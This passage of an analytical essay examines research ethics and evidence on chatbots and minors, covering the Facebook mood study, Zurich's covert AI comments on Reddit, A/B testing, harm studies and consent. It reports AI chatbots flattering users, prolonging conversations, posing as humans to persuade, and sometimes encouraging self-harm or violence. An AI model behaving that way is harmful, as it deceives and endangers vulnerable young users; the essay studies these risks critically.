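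The paper claimed that all users had agreed to Facebook's data policy before opening an account, "constituting informed consent for this research". But the policy in force in January 2012 did not mention research. Facebook added the word that May, four months after the experiment, according to EPIC's *In re*, a case summary by a US privacy group that complained to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Even if the policy had mentioned research, users would not have learned from it about this study or how to decline it.

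Nobody outside the company reviewed the plan in any depth, either. Cornell's board decided that the study was not its responsibility because Facebook had run it for internal purposes and the Cornell professor had seen only results. The editor who handled the paper accepted this, telling the *Wall Street Journal*, "I was relying on Cornell's judgment," and adding that Cornell seemed to have relied on Facebook's (*Facebook Study Sparks Soul-Searching and Ethical Questions*, republished by business.mega.mu, 2014). A former Facebook data scientist said in the same report that his team had no internal review board and could run almost any test that didn't annoy users.

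In a letter to the FTC, the University of Maryland Carey School of Law (2014) objected that the Cornell researchers had helped design the experiment and so had taken part in research on human subjects. That seems right, because the paper credits all three authors with the design. If a university can avoid review by leaving the manipulation to a company, it could do the same with a study of chatbots and children.

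Verma was milder, writing that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the Common Rule and that the journal had been entitled to publish the paper. But Verma called it "a matter of concern" that Facebook's practices might not have been fully consistent with obtaining informed consent and letting participants opt out. The journal did not retract the paper.

The sample probably included minors. Facebook accepted users from age 13, and the only selection criterion in the paper is that people viewed the site in English. In June 2014 the company acknowledged that under-18s might have been in the study and said it had since introduced three internal reviews for proposed research. The paper has no separate results for minors, so it doesn't show whether they reacted more strongly than adults.

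### The University of Zurich's study on Reddit

University researchers with an ethics board can also experiment on people without asking. In 2024, researchers from the University of Zurich began secretly posting AI-written comments in r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users invite others to argue with their opinions. Sen and colleagues report that the accounts posed as real people, including a rape survivor and a therapist, and adapted their arguments to what users had shared online. The accounts posted about 1,700 comments. Sen and colleagues give the period as a month, while *Public Discourse Sandbox* (Radivojevic, Reinking and colleagues, 2025) gives it as "months".

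The university's ethics board had warned that the project would be exceptionally challenging, because the researchers should tell participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. Radivojevic and colleagues report that the researchers later changed the design without informing the board. When the study became known, the forum's moderators and Reddit protested, and Reddit threatened legal action. The researchers decided not to publish. Reddit accepts users aged 13 and over, so some of the people the researchers tried to persuade may have been minors.

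The Zurich team deceived people more seriously than developers do in a typical chatbot test. Its targets thought they were arguing with a person, whereas a ChatGPT user knows she is talking to a company's product. An undisclosed chatbot test is closer to Facebook's experiment, in which users knew whose site they were on but not that their feeds had changed. The chatbot manipulation is more intimate, though, because the developer changes the replies a teenager gets when she confides in the chatbot, rather than filtering posts that friends wrote for many readers.

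Both studies also became scandals because someone outside found out about them. A Yale sociologist who had worked with Facebook data complained to the *Journal* that critics were attacking Facebook for publishing its research, when businesses run A/B trials on everyone every day without publishing the results. He had a point about the incentives, because a company that is criticized only when it publishes can avoid criticism by keeping its tests secret, and parents and researchers then learn less about the product.

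### The A/B illusion

Michelle Meyer, a US bioethicist and lawyer, has made the most developed defence of product tests. In July 2014 she published a statement in *Nature*, signed by 32 other ethicists, arguing that the Facebook study was controversial but "not an egregious breach of either ethics or law". She expanded the argument in *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation* (2015), attributing much of the outrage to a mistake she called the "A/B illusion".

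A company can choose version A or version B for all its users on a hunch, and hardly anyone objects. If it gives half of them A and half B to find out which is better, people accuse it of experimenting on them. Yet nobody in the test gets anything the company couldn't have given everyone, and the only difference is that someone learns something. On this view, the critics are comparing the test with a safe, well-understood status quo that doesn't exist.

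Facebook's feed shows why the argument is persuasive. The company was already deciding which posts people saw. Some researchers suspected that friends' good news made users feel worse by comparison, and others suspected that seeing friends' unhappiness made users unhappy too. If either group was right, the ordinary feed was already affecting people's moods, and nobody knew in which direction, so leaving the feed unchanged would not have protected them.

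Meyer, Patrick Heck, Christopher Chabris and colleagues later tested whether people reason this way, in *Objecting to Experiments that Compare Two Unobjectionable Policies or Treatments* (2019). In 16 studies, 5,873 participants read about a decision-maker who imposed option A, imposed option B, or ran a randomised test of both. In one story, a hospital director wanted doctors to follow a safety checklist and could print it on their badges or put it on posters. Participants often found the test less appropriate than imposing either option.

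The argument is strong when both versions are acceptable, as with badges and posters, but weaker when one may be harmful. Robert Mislavsky, Berkeley Dietvorst and Uri Simonsohn found in *Critical Condition* (2020) that people disliked corporate experiments no more than they disliked the worst version being tested. Someone who objects to testing an emotionally manipulative persona on 15-year-olds may object just as much to giving it to all of them, in which case her objection to the test does not rest on an illusion.

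Testing a risky version can be better than releasing it untested, depending on what the company measures. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million users under 18, and 1% of them would suffer serious distress in a given month anyway. A new version raises this to 1.1%. If the company releases it to all of them, it causes 10,000 additional cases that month. If the company first compares the old and new versions for a month in two groups of 100,000, the new version causes about 100 additional cases, and the groups show roughly 1,000 and 1,100 cases. More often than not, the company could distinguish that difference from chance and cancel the wider release.

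With groups of 10,000, the size Chai used, the figures would be about 100 and 110, and chance could easily explain the gap. If the company counts only return visits, groups of any size may mislead it. If distressed teenagers come back more often, the test would favour the harmful version, and the company would release it to all 10 million with more confidence than if it had never run the test. The defence of A/B testing is that testers learn what is good for people, so it applies only to tests that can show this.

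Meyer also tends to assume that the alternative to testing a version is imposing it untested. A chatbot developer can usually test it on adult volunteers first, which keeps the obvious failures away from minors. The order of testing matters more when the subjects are children, because they are less able to notice a problem and refuse.

Skipping the test does not make a release more acceptable. If a warmer chatbot persona is too risky to A/B test on 5,000 teenagers, it is too risky to release to all teenage users untested. Critics who object only to the tests would leave companies free to release the persona to all of them without collecting any data, which is more dangerous.

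### Technology as a social experiment

In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016), Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, calls a technology experimental if people still have too little experience with it to assess its risks and benefits well. Some effects appear only when many people use the technology in ordinary life, so introducing it is a social experiment, even if no one assigns users to groups or writes down a hypothesis.

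Van de Poel proposes 16 conditions for carrying out such experiments responsibly, and derives them from four principles familiar in medical ethics.

| Principle | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | There is no other reasonable way to learn about the risks; monitoring that respects privacy; ability and willingness to adapt or stop; containment of risks; deliberate scaling up; flexibility, without lock-in; no damage to people's resilience |
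| Doing good | Reasonable expectation of social benefit; clear responsibilities |
| Respecting autonomy | People know about the experiment; democratically legitimate bodies approve it; people can influence it; people can withdraw |
| Justice | Vulnerable people stay out, get extra protection or benefit especially; fair distribution of risks and benefits; reversal of harm or, failing that, compensation |

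Chatbots meet some of these conditions better than most technologies. A developer can change its model for every user within a day, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the GPT-4o update, which isn't possible with a bridge or a pesticide. It is also reasonable to expect benefits, because many teenagers use chatbots for schoolwork.

Developers do worse on scaling up. In van de Poel's scheme, a developer would start small and expand as it learned, so that an error would reach few people. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within three years about two-thirds of American teenagers were using chatbots. A five-year study of children that began at ChatGPT's release could not have reported its results before most teenagers were users.

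Protections for vulnerable people also came late. OpenAI added parental controls and extra protections for teenagers' accounts only in September 2025, nearly three years after it released ChatGPT. In the United States, developers did not need a public body's approval before offering general-purpose chatbots to minors, so it was mostly the companies selling them that decided the risks were acceptable.

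Withdrawing is hard because a girl who deletes her account will still have teachers who assign work that uses chatbots and friends who confide in them. If chatbots change how teenagers make friends, they may also change how she does. An ordinary consent form could not cover these effects, which is one reason van de Poel adds collective approval and influence to individual information.

A common objection to this approach is that it makes nearly everything an experiment. Television and the smartphone also changed childhood before anyone understood the effects, and if they count as experiments too, calling chatbots an experiment is a weak criticism. Van de Poel can accept most of this, because his conditions concern how to release a new technology, not whether releasing one is wrong. A more serious problem is that the conditions conflict. For example, good monitoring for distress would require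 a company to read more of what minors write, and the framework does not specify how much privacy a given gain in safety is worth.

A general release is also a poor experiment because everyone gets the new version at once, which leaves no comparison group. If teenagers' moods worsen that month, the cause could be the chatbot, exams or the weather. Developers therefore have reason to run more careful tests, with better measures and with people who have agreed to take part.

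### What is right about "unwitting subject"

The word "unwitting" is mostly fair. Many children know in a general way that chatbots may learn from them, but not when a company is testing something on them or what it hopes to find out. Adults are not much better informed. The psychologist Tal Yarkoni had defended the Facebook study partly by arguing that most people realise websites constantly manipulate what they see. Within days, in *In defense of In Defense of Facebook* (2014), he admitted that he was wrong and that a surprisingly large number of people had been unaware of this. Better-informed users could not have found out the details either. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci asked in MIT Technology Review (2014) what else Facebook did every day, and answered that "we have no idea".

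A minor in an undisclosed A/B test of a chatbot's emotional tone is, in a moral sense, a research subject. The company deliberately changes how it treats her to learn from her reaction, which is why people want protection when they take part in research. It would be strange if she needed less protection because the company funded the study itself.

Calling minors who use chatbots "research subjects" overstates their legal status. In the United States, most are not human subjects under the Common Rule, and a company that tests on them without consent is usually not breaking research regulations, though it may be breaking other laws. The term also fits poorly when a minor is using the same version as everyone else. She is exposed to an experimental technology, and the developer may owe her a great deal as a result, but nobody is comparing her with a control group. If the company trains on her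 chats, she is also a source of data, which raises questions of privacy and permission more than of experimentation.

Calling minors who use chatbots research subjects can also mislead by suggesting that they get nothing from the arrangement. Most chose to use the chatbot, and many find it useful, whereas the subjects of a covert study like the University of Zurich's had not chosen to talk to a machine.

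No one outside the companies knows how many minors have been in tests of a chatbot's emotional tone. Developers do not routinely publish lists of their A/B tests or the ages of the people in them, so a parent who suspects that their child was in one has no ordinary way to check.

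## What is known about psychological harm to minors?

Researchers know more about how chatbots affect adults than about how they affect minors. The most rigorous studies, which randomly assign people to different chatbots or to none, have mostly recruited adults. Most studies of minors question them only once, so these studies can't show whether a chatbot worsened anyone's mental health.

### Trials and other experiments

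*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial that OpenAI ran with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The researchers asked 981 adults (mean age 39.9) to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to type, speak to a neutral voice or speak to an emotionally engaging voice, and to discuss personal subjects, impersonal subjects or anything they liked. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning compulsive use that damages the rest of someone's life.

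In a month-long study, people who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end, even after the researchers adjusted for where they had started on each measure. However, participants chose how long to chat beyond the required five minutes, so unhappier people may have chatted more.

The randomised comparisons gave less alarming results. Among people who used the chatbot the same amount, those who spoke to it, in either of its voices, were somewhat less lonely and less dependent than those who typed. People assigned personal topics were slightly lonelier than those who chose their own, but also less dependent. Loneliness fell a little across the whole sample, and so did contact with other people. No group went without a chatbot, so the time of year could explain both changes.

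Participants averaged 5.3 minutes of use a day, and the heaviest user averaged 28. They are not representative of a teenager who talks to a companion chatbot for hours every evening.

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial in which 183 participants either chatted daily with an AI companion or, as a control, played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or human relationships, and a follow-up four weeks later found that the word games were more habit-forming than the companion. This is evidence against the idea that companions are addictive for everyone. But a trial of this size could easily miss a small average effect, and it would provide almost no evidence about a rare, severe one.

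Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) ran one of the few experiments on minors, reported in *I am here for you*. They recruited 284 American children aged 11 to 15, each with a parent, and obtained the parents' consent, the children's assent and an ethics board's approval. Every child read two short conversations in which a pupil complains to a chatbot that their ideas were ignored by classmates. The chatbot gives similar advice in both. In one, it writes like a friend who cares and will always be there, and in the other, it is kind but explains that AI has no feelings.

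The children rated the friendly chatbot higher for emotional closeness (3.62 against 2.83 on a five-point scale), human likeness (4.03 against 3.30) and trust (3.95 against 3.64). The difference in helpfulness was not statistically significant. Of the children who gave a clear answer, 67% preferred the friendly chatbot and 14% the plainer one. Among parents, the figures were 53% and 29%. Children who preferred the friendly chatbot reported more anxiety and stress than those who preferred the plainer one, and their parents described poorer family relationships.

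The experiment is good evidence that a chatbot's style affects how close and trustworthy it seems to 11- to 15-year-olds. The style may not explain the whole difference, though, because the imaginary pupil also sounds more upset in the friendly conversation. The experiment doesn't show that the style harms children, because the participants read someone else's conversations for a few minutes and nobody measured whether they came to rely on a chatbot.

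### Studies that follow young people over time

Researchers can see whether distress or dependence comes first by surveying the same minors more than once. *AI Technology panic* (Huang, Lai and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 3,843 Chinese pupils, with an average age of 13, in the spring and autumn terms of 2022. The share classed as dependent on AI rose from 17% to 24%. Anxiety and depression in spring predicted dependence in autumn, but dependence in spring did not predict later anxiety or depression. Pupils' use of AI to escape their problems or for company accounted for part of the link between earlier distress and later dependence.

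This suggests that teenagers' AI use is more a result of their troubles than a cause. However, the researchers collected nearly all the data before ChatGPT existed, and they asked about AI in general, including voice assistants. About 1,200 of the original 5,057 pupils dropped out of the study, and they differed from the rest in anxiety, depression and dependence.

*Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* surveyed students three times. Those who felt more supported by AI at the second survey were less lonely at the third. But feeling supported also predicted more anxiety about social situations, which in turn predicted more loneliness.

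Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues (2026), in *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, found no research that had followed young people to learn how chatbots affect suicide risk, help-seeking or treatment. They work for Crisis Text Line, a text-message support service, so they have an interest in how chatbots compare with human help. But Nagata, Hur and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, also concluded that the evidence does not point to chatbots as a direct cause of suicidal thoughts or behaviour in adolescents.

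### Surveys

Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, as 404 Media reported in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (November 2026). A third had used AI as a companion, and 68% had asked it for advice. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but about 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship. Even if the remaining 7% all used AI as a companion, nearly four in five companion users would still have such a friendship.

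Mitch Prinstein, a psychologist at the University of North Carolina, surveyed more than 2,000 middle schoolers in one US state. According to SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026), roughly two to four children in every classroom told him they would rather interact with an AI than with another child.

Estimates of how many minors use chatbots for their mental health vary widely. *AI Chatbots Often Used by Teens for Mental Health Advice* (Gotkine, 2026) puts the figure at almost one in five adolescents. *AI chatbots are becoming part of teenage mental health support* (Sandle, 2026) puts it at nearly 3% of adolescents in England, with much higher use among vulnerable and marginalised young people. Much of the gap may come from the questions asked, since a teenager who complains to ChatGPT about a friend may not think of it as mental health support.

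Nagata and colleagues cite a survey of 3,466 American adolescents in which 14.7% said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves and 13.0% said one had encouraged suicidal thoughts. Younger adolescents reported both more often. These figures are hard to interpret because the respondents decided for themselves what counted as encouragement. They also look high compared with Common Sense Media's finding that 17% of young chatbot users had been shown or told anything unsuitable.

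What people use chatbots for may matter more than how much they use them. Nagata and colleagues describe a study of young adults in which those who used AI for emotional support had more depression and anxiety, while those who used it for learning and exploration had less. Neuroscience News' *One in Three Young Adults Turn to AI Chatbots for Mental Health* (2026) covers a survey of 1,500 Americans in which the 34% who had sought such support reported more symptoms than the rest. The same results would appear if chatbots had no effect and unhappy people looked for comfort more often.

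### Chat logs and case reports

The JCOTS staff describe a 2026 study of chat logs containing more than 390,000 messages from 19 users who said that long chatbot use had severely harmed them. When these users disclosed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm in 56.4% of cases and encouraged or facilitated it in almost 10%. When they expressed thoughts of violence towards others, the chatbots encouraged them in a third of cases.

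These replies are alarming, but the researchers chose people who had already come to harm, so the percentages don't apply to ordinary users. The study also had no comparison group of similar people whose chatbots replied better.

Research on teenagers has relied more on their public posts. Another study in the JCOTS review examined 318 Reddit posts about Character.AI by people who gave their age as 13 to 17. Many described starting with creative play or a wish for support, followed by obsessive use, lost sleep, falling marks and withdrawal from friends. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) sorted teen-relevant Reddit discussions of companions into 53 topics, ranging from identity exploration to dependence. Teenagers who post about a companion are probably among its most committed users, so the posts describe problems in detail but don't show how common they are.

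Case reports cover the most serious outcomes but are the weakest evidence that chatbots caused them. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* reviews 71 news articles about 36 people who had a psychiatric crisis around the time they used a chatbot. The crises included psychosis, self-harm and suicide, and some have led to lawsuits. According to *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, a later synthesis, the severe outcomes fell disproportionately on adolescents. That could mean adolescents are more vulnerable, but newspapers are also more likely to cover a child's death than an adult's.

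Clinicians see something similar in their own patients. In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, they describe a minority of users who drift towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks, sometimes even though no single chatbot reply looks dangerous. Such accounts help researchers decide what to study, and a developer that has read them can no longer claim that this harm is unforeseeable.

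### OpenAI's estimate of suicidal users

In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time:

0.0015 × 800,000,000 = 1,200,000 people a week.

OpenAI gave the same percentage, 0.15%, for users who showed possible emotional attachment to ChatGPT, but the two groups may not be the same people. By September 2026, the company reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*. At that size, 0.15% would be 1.8 million people, although new models and new users may have changed the percentage.

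OpenAI's estimate of 1.2 million counts users in distress, whether or not ChatGPT caused it. If 1.1 million of the 800 million users would have been in distress without ChatGPT, the product added 100,000 people to the total. If 1.3 million would have been, it reduced the total by 100,000. OpenAI would count 1.2 million in both cases. To tell them apart, researchers would need to know how similar people fare without the chatbot.

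The count is also uncertain. Some people plan suicide without mentioning it to ChatGPT, and because signs of such planning are so rare in conversations, small errors in detecting them change the total a great deal. OpenAI gave no separate figure for minors. Still, a company that knows of a million such conversations a week can foresee that its chatbot will reply to people in danger.

### How chatbots might cause harm

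Researchers and critics suspect five features in particular. The experimental evidence for them is uneven, and very little of it comes from minors.

| Feature | Experimental evidence | Who took part |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Affects how people handle conflict and feel about human company | General samples, not minors in particular |
| Human-like style | Raises trust and closeness; mixed results on dependence | Ages 11–15 for trust and closeness; adults for dependence |
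| Prolonging conversations | Developers can lengthen use; no trial shows that this causes harm | Users in general |
| Memory | No direct test of harm | Nobody |
| Failure to direct users to help | Chatbots fail in simulations; effects on users unknown | Simulated teenagers |

The evidence of harm is strongest for sycophancy. In an experiment that the JCOTS staff describe, researchers assigned a representative sample of 3,000 people to different chatbots. Those who received uncritical affirmation found that later conversations with people took more effort, and they were less satisfied with their social lives offline. Nagata and colleagues cite research in which a single sycophantic conversation left people surer of themselves and less willing to accept responsibility in a dispute. A 15-year-old who has fallen out with her friends might be affected more strongly, because she is still learning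 how to repair a friendship, but nobody seems to have tested this.

Kim and colleagues found that a human-like style makes a chatbot more appealing to young adolescents, but appeal does not always lead to dependence. In a trial by Fang and colleagues, adults who typed had more emotional conversations than those who heard an expressive voice, contrary to the assumption in some earlier research that a more human-like chatbot would draw people in more deeply.

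Experiments by Chai Research and Meta showed that developers can make people use chatbots more, and the MIT and OpenAI trial linked heavier use to worse outcomes. But no published trial has randomly assigned people to chat longer and then measured their sleep, mood or friendships, so it is unclear whether making conversations longer causes harm.

A chatbot's memory may contribute to harm indirectly, since OpenAI found that it sometimes made sycophancy worse. It may also deepen attachment by giving the user and the chatbot a shared past. Interviews in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of companion chatbot users, suggest that people who had grown used to a particular kind of affection could become distressed when the chatbot's behaviour changed. If that happens to minors too, an update could hurt an attached teenager even when the new version is safer for everyone else.

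Researchers pose as teenagers to test whether chatbots direct users to help. *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* reports a test of 25 chatbots in simulated health crises. According to the JCOTS staff's summary, general-purpose chatbots responded appropriately more than 80% of the time and companion chatbots 22.2% of the time. In *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, ten therapy bots endorsed a harmful idea in 19 of 60 opportunities, and nine of the ten bots supported a depressed girl's wish to stay in her room for a month.

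These are faults in the products, but their effect on real teenagers is unknown. Even a correct referral may achieve little. Zuromski and colleagues cite interviews with adults who had used chatbots in a crisis. The chatbots had suggested calling a crisis line, but none of the adults reported doing so.

### Why cause is hard to establish

Loneliness can be a cause of chatbot use as easily as an effect of it. *Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence* reports that, among surveyed adolescents, those who had suffered more emotional abuse were more anxious and more dependent on AI. It is more plausible that they sought a safe listener than that the chatbot led to the abuse. Both can also happen to the same person, as when a lonely boy starts using a companion chatbot and then stops accepting invitations.

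The products also change faster than researchers can study them. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models for flattery, emotional claims, attempts to keep users talking and similar behaviour. Grok's rate of such behaviour fell from 67.3% to 13.8% in 19 months, while models from DeepSeek and Qwen stayed near 60%. These rates overstate how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use, because the researchers chose messages that had already triggered it in at least one model. But a change as large as Grok's means that a two-year study of "chatbot use" would average results from very different products.

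Developers hold most of the data that could help show whether chatbots harm minors psychologically. They know which version of a chatbot each user had, for how long, and often what the user said, while outside researchers usually depend on what teenagers remember and are willing to report. Fang and colleagues could analyse more than 300,000 messages because OpenAI took part, and four of the eleven authors worked at the company. Such partnerships also give a company influence over research on its own product.

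Finally, a trial that might harm children is hard to justify. No ethics board should let researchers give lonely 14-year-olds a highly sycophantic AI companion to see whether they deteriorate. A safer design would recruit teenagers who already use companions heavily and ask a random half to cut down. Researchers would need to support anyone who found that difficult, and the results would apply only to teenagers willing to take part.

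No such trials with minors exist yet. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (2026), a synthesis of the evidence, warns that adult findings do not automatically carry over to minors, though they give reason for concern. Adolescents may be more sensitive to a chatbot's approval, but they may also have advantages that many adults lack, such as seeing friends at school every day.

### Benefits

The evidence for benefits has the same weaknesses as the evidence for harm. In an earlier Common Sense Media survey that the JCOTS staff cite, nearly 40% of teenagers who used AI companions said they had applied social skills practised with the AI to real relationships. About a third of companion users said they had felt uncomfortable with something the companion said or did. Both figures are teenagers' own judgements, so anyone who accepts the reported discomfort as a sign of harm should also take the reported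 social benefit seriously.

Teenagers value a listener that is always available and doesn't judge them. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* reviews studies of users in general, which describe people who feel less isolated and use chatbots to vent about small things or rehearse a conversation. Sandle reports that adolescents in England mostly use chatbots in addition to their usual sources of help. That weakens the claim that chatbots displace friends and counsellors, although it doesn't rule out displacement for a minority.

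Chatbots built for treatment have better evidence behind them than consumer products, but their effects may not last. In one study in the JCOTS review, symptoms of depression and anxiety improved after two months, but the benefit was negligible by three months. Treatment chatbots also usually include clinical supervision, which users of general-purpose chatbots do not get.

The benefit of AI for schoolwork depends on how pupils use it. Nagata and colleagues cite studies in which people with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) said that AI helps them start tasks, plan and stay organised. But Saha and colleagues found studies in which children copied AI-written text or asked for the full answer before trying a problem. Pupils can hand in better homework with AI whether or not they have learned more.

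Chatbots may matter most to minors who have no one else to ask. A girl whose parents cause her distress can't easily confide in them, and she may have no money or permission to see a therapist. The friendly chatbot in the experiment by Kim and colleagues appealed most to children with poorer family relationships, which is probably both a warning about vulnerable children and a sign that the chatbot meets a need. A participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* was sad to be confiding in an AI "because it feels like I have no one else". For someone in that position, the relevant comparison is between a chatbot and nobody, which researchers have hardly studied in minors.

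### Does thin evidence justify action?

The JCOTS staff concede that there is little scientific evidence that chatbots' design causes emotional harm at the population level. They nevertheless concluded in August 2026 that "the observable risks warrant legislative action". They reasoned that some users have suffered extreme harm, that companies have not shown enough commitment to safety on their own, and that legislators can require the disclosures researchers need.

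Researchers still dispute social media's effects on children after many years, and governments that waited for an answer left companies to regulate themselves. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* argues that waiting poses a similar problem with chatbots, because each model update changes what a long study was meant to measure.

This inference is open to reasonable objections. Reports of tragedies don't establish how many would have happened anyway, and nobody keeps a matching record of people whom a chatbot helped through distress. The social media precedent can also support the opposite conclusion. A 2019 review of more than 80 studies and earlier reviews, cited by the JCOTS staff, found only a small negative correlation between digital technology and adolescents' well-being, and much of the research was of poor quality. Huang, Lai and colleagues consider "excessive panic" about AI dependence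 unnecessary. Restrictions can also do harm if they take away support that some minors rely on or push them towards products with weaker safeguards.

How much evidence a rule needs should depend on what minors would lose if it proved unnecessary. A requirement that chatbots never encourage a child to self-harm is justified without an estimate of average effects, because children lose nothing of value by it. Requiring companies to report serious incidents and share data with researchers is also easy to defend, since it would improve the evidence. A ban on all emotional conversation with minors is much harder to justify, because it would take something from many teenagers to protect an unknown number. The principles set out by the JCOTS staff, who favour rules about design features, more transparency and a review of each law's effects after it passes, mostly fit this distinction.

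## Can minors or their parents give valid consent?

Even when nobody knows how likely a product is to harm people, the company can point out that its users agreed to use it. Chatbot users usually agree by clicking a button. A child who opens a ChatGPT account gives a name, states that she is at least 13 and presses "Continue". By doing so, she accepts terms that require her to have a parent's permission, whether or not she has it.

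A click counts as informed consent only if the person clicking has relevant information, understands it, has a real chance to refuse and can withdraw later. A 10-year-old, a 15-year-old and a parent fall short of these conditions in different ways.

### What the person clicking knows

None of the three is likely to learn much from the terms. Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as they stood in November 2025. They cite earlier research showing that people rarely read terms, that the language is often too difficult for users to fully consent to, and that privacy policies have become longer and harder to read over more than 20 years. They did not measure the reading level of the five companies' terms, but they found the terms vague in places and Google's scattered across several documents.

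A parent who reads a chatbot's terms carefully may still not expect some of its main uses, such as answering health questions. OpenAI's terms stated that its services were not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition. In January 2026, the company launched ChatGPT Health and announced that more than 230 million people a week were asking ChatGPT about health and wellness.

How well a minor can understand a clear explanation depends on age. In 1982 the psychologists Lois Weithorn and Susan Campbell asked 96 people aged 9, 14, 18 and 21 to make hypothetical medical decisions. The 14-year-olds did about as well as the adults. The 9-year-olds understood less and reasoned less well, but they still tended to express sensible preferences. A 10-year-old can therefore probably say something worth considering about whether she wants a company to use her chats, which is what assent requires,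 without being able to consent on her own.

Adolescents' judgement also depends on the situation. Grace Icenogle and colleagues (2019) tested 5,227 people aged 10 to 30 in 11 countries and found that reasoning and memory reached adult levels at around 16, while self-restraint and related traits kept maturing after 18. In a card game designed by Bernd Figner and colleagues (2009), teenagers took more risks than adults when they turned cards over one by one and saw each result immediately, but not when they had to decide in advance how many cards to turn.

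A card game is very different from a chatbot, but the difference between calm and emotional decisions matters for when a company asks for consent. A 15-year-old who reads a clear explanation while calm may understand it nearly as well as her mother. She is much less able to make a considered choice at midnight, halfway through a conversation about a break-up, when giving a thumbs-up can let OpenAI use the whole conversation for training. If developers want meaningful consent from teenagers, they should ask for it outside the chat and let teenagers change their minds the next day.

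A parent has adult judgement that the 15-year-old lacks, but usually knows less about what happens in the chats. Many parents don't know their child has an account. Those who do may judge the chatbot by how kind it sounds, as many parents did in the experiment by Kim and colleagues.

Even with more careful drafting, a developer could not tell a parent how likely a warmer persona is to make a lonely child dependent, because no one has measured it. People do sometimes consent to unknown risks, as volunteers do in the first human trial of a drug, but the researchers tell them that the risks are unknown, watch them closely and stop if something goes wrong. A family that accepts a chatbot's terms gets no such warning or supervision, so it has not given informed consent to the psychological risk, however carefully it read the terms.

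The terms are also take-it-or-leave-it, so parents face much the same pressure as their daughter if refusing means that she can't do her homework.

### Four permissions in one click

A company may treat one click as permission to do four things, which a family could reasonably answer differently.

| What the company does | What the family would need to know | What could happen if they refuse |
|---|---|---|
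| Provides the chatbot | What it is for and its known faults | The child has no account |
| Stores the chats | For how long, and who may read them | The company deletes them after a short period |
| Trains models on the chats | That the effect may be permanent | The child keeps chatting, without training |
| Places the child in a test | What will change, for how long, and what the company will measure | The child keeps the ordinary version |

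Providing the chatbot requires some storage, since the model needs the earlier messages to continue a conversation. Training the model and testing a new persona don't help the girl with tonight's question, and mainly serve the company and its future users. Agreeing to use a chatbot therefore does not imply agreeing to training or testing, any more than a patient who agrees to a blood test has agreed to join a drug trial. A girl who refuses training may also still be included in a test.

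Neither a child nor her parents can estimate what she is giving up when she accepts the bundle in exchange for a free service. This makes her poorly placed to agree to it, even if developers could argue that the exchange is fair and that adults often accept similar ones, some of them knowingly. Offering separate choices would also cost the company fairly little, since ChatGPT already has a setting that controls whether conversations are used for training.

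### Can a minor be bound by terms of use?

In most of the United States, a minor who makes a contract can cancel ("disaffirm") it until they turn 18 and for a reasonable time afterwards. The main exception is contracts for necessities, such as food and lodging. The adult or company on the other side does not have this right to cancel.

A minor who disaffirms the terms can also escape a clause that sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. A California appeal court accepted this in *J.R. v. Electronic Arts* (2024), a case about purchases in a video game. But in *K.F.C. v. Snap* (2022), a federal appeals court in Chicago required a girl who had joined Snapchat at 11 to arbitrate. Her contract was voidable, meaning it stood until she cancelled it, so the court left the arbitrator to decide whether her age released her from it.

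A minor who wants to disaffirm, or cancel, an agreement with a chatbot company may also have to stop using the chatbot. In *C.M.D. v. Facebook* (2015), minors objected to the use of their names and pictures in advertisements. The appeals court for California and other western states held that by continuing to use Facebook after they sued, the minors had shown that they did not intend to disaffirm.

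### The class action over children's ChatGPT data

In a lawsuit filed against OpenAI on 13 October 2026, a parent identified as Jane Doe tries to avoid these problems by arguing that the terms never bound children. She sued in federal court in northern California on behalf of two children in Hawaii, and she wants to represent everyone in the United States who clicked "Continue" while under 18 and then sent ChatGPT any data from November 2022 onwards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Sued in Federal Class Action Over Children's ChatGPT Data* (2026) quotes the complaint at length. No court has ruled on its allegations.

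*Hawaii Mother Sues OpenAI Over Children's Data* (Maxwell, 2026) describes a complaint involving a 12-year-old girl who began using ChatGPT in February 2026. She allegedly started with questions about dinner and homework. Later she sent selfies because she was worried about acne, and asked about her cheeks and what a normal weight was for her age. Her 16-year-old brother used the chatbot for schoolwork and relationship advice, and uploaded photos of himself and his surroundings. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT's memory, follow-up questions and mirroring of a user's style drew out increasingly sensitive information, and that OpenAI builds a profile of each child and trains its models on the data.

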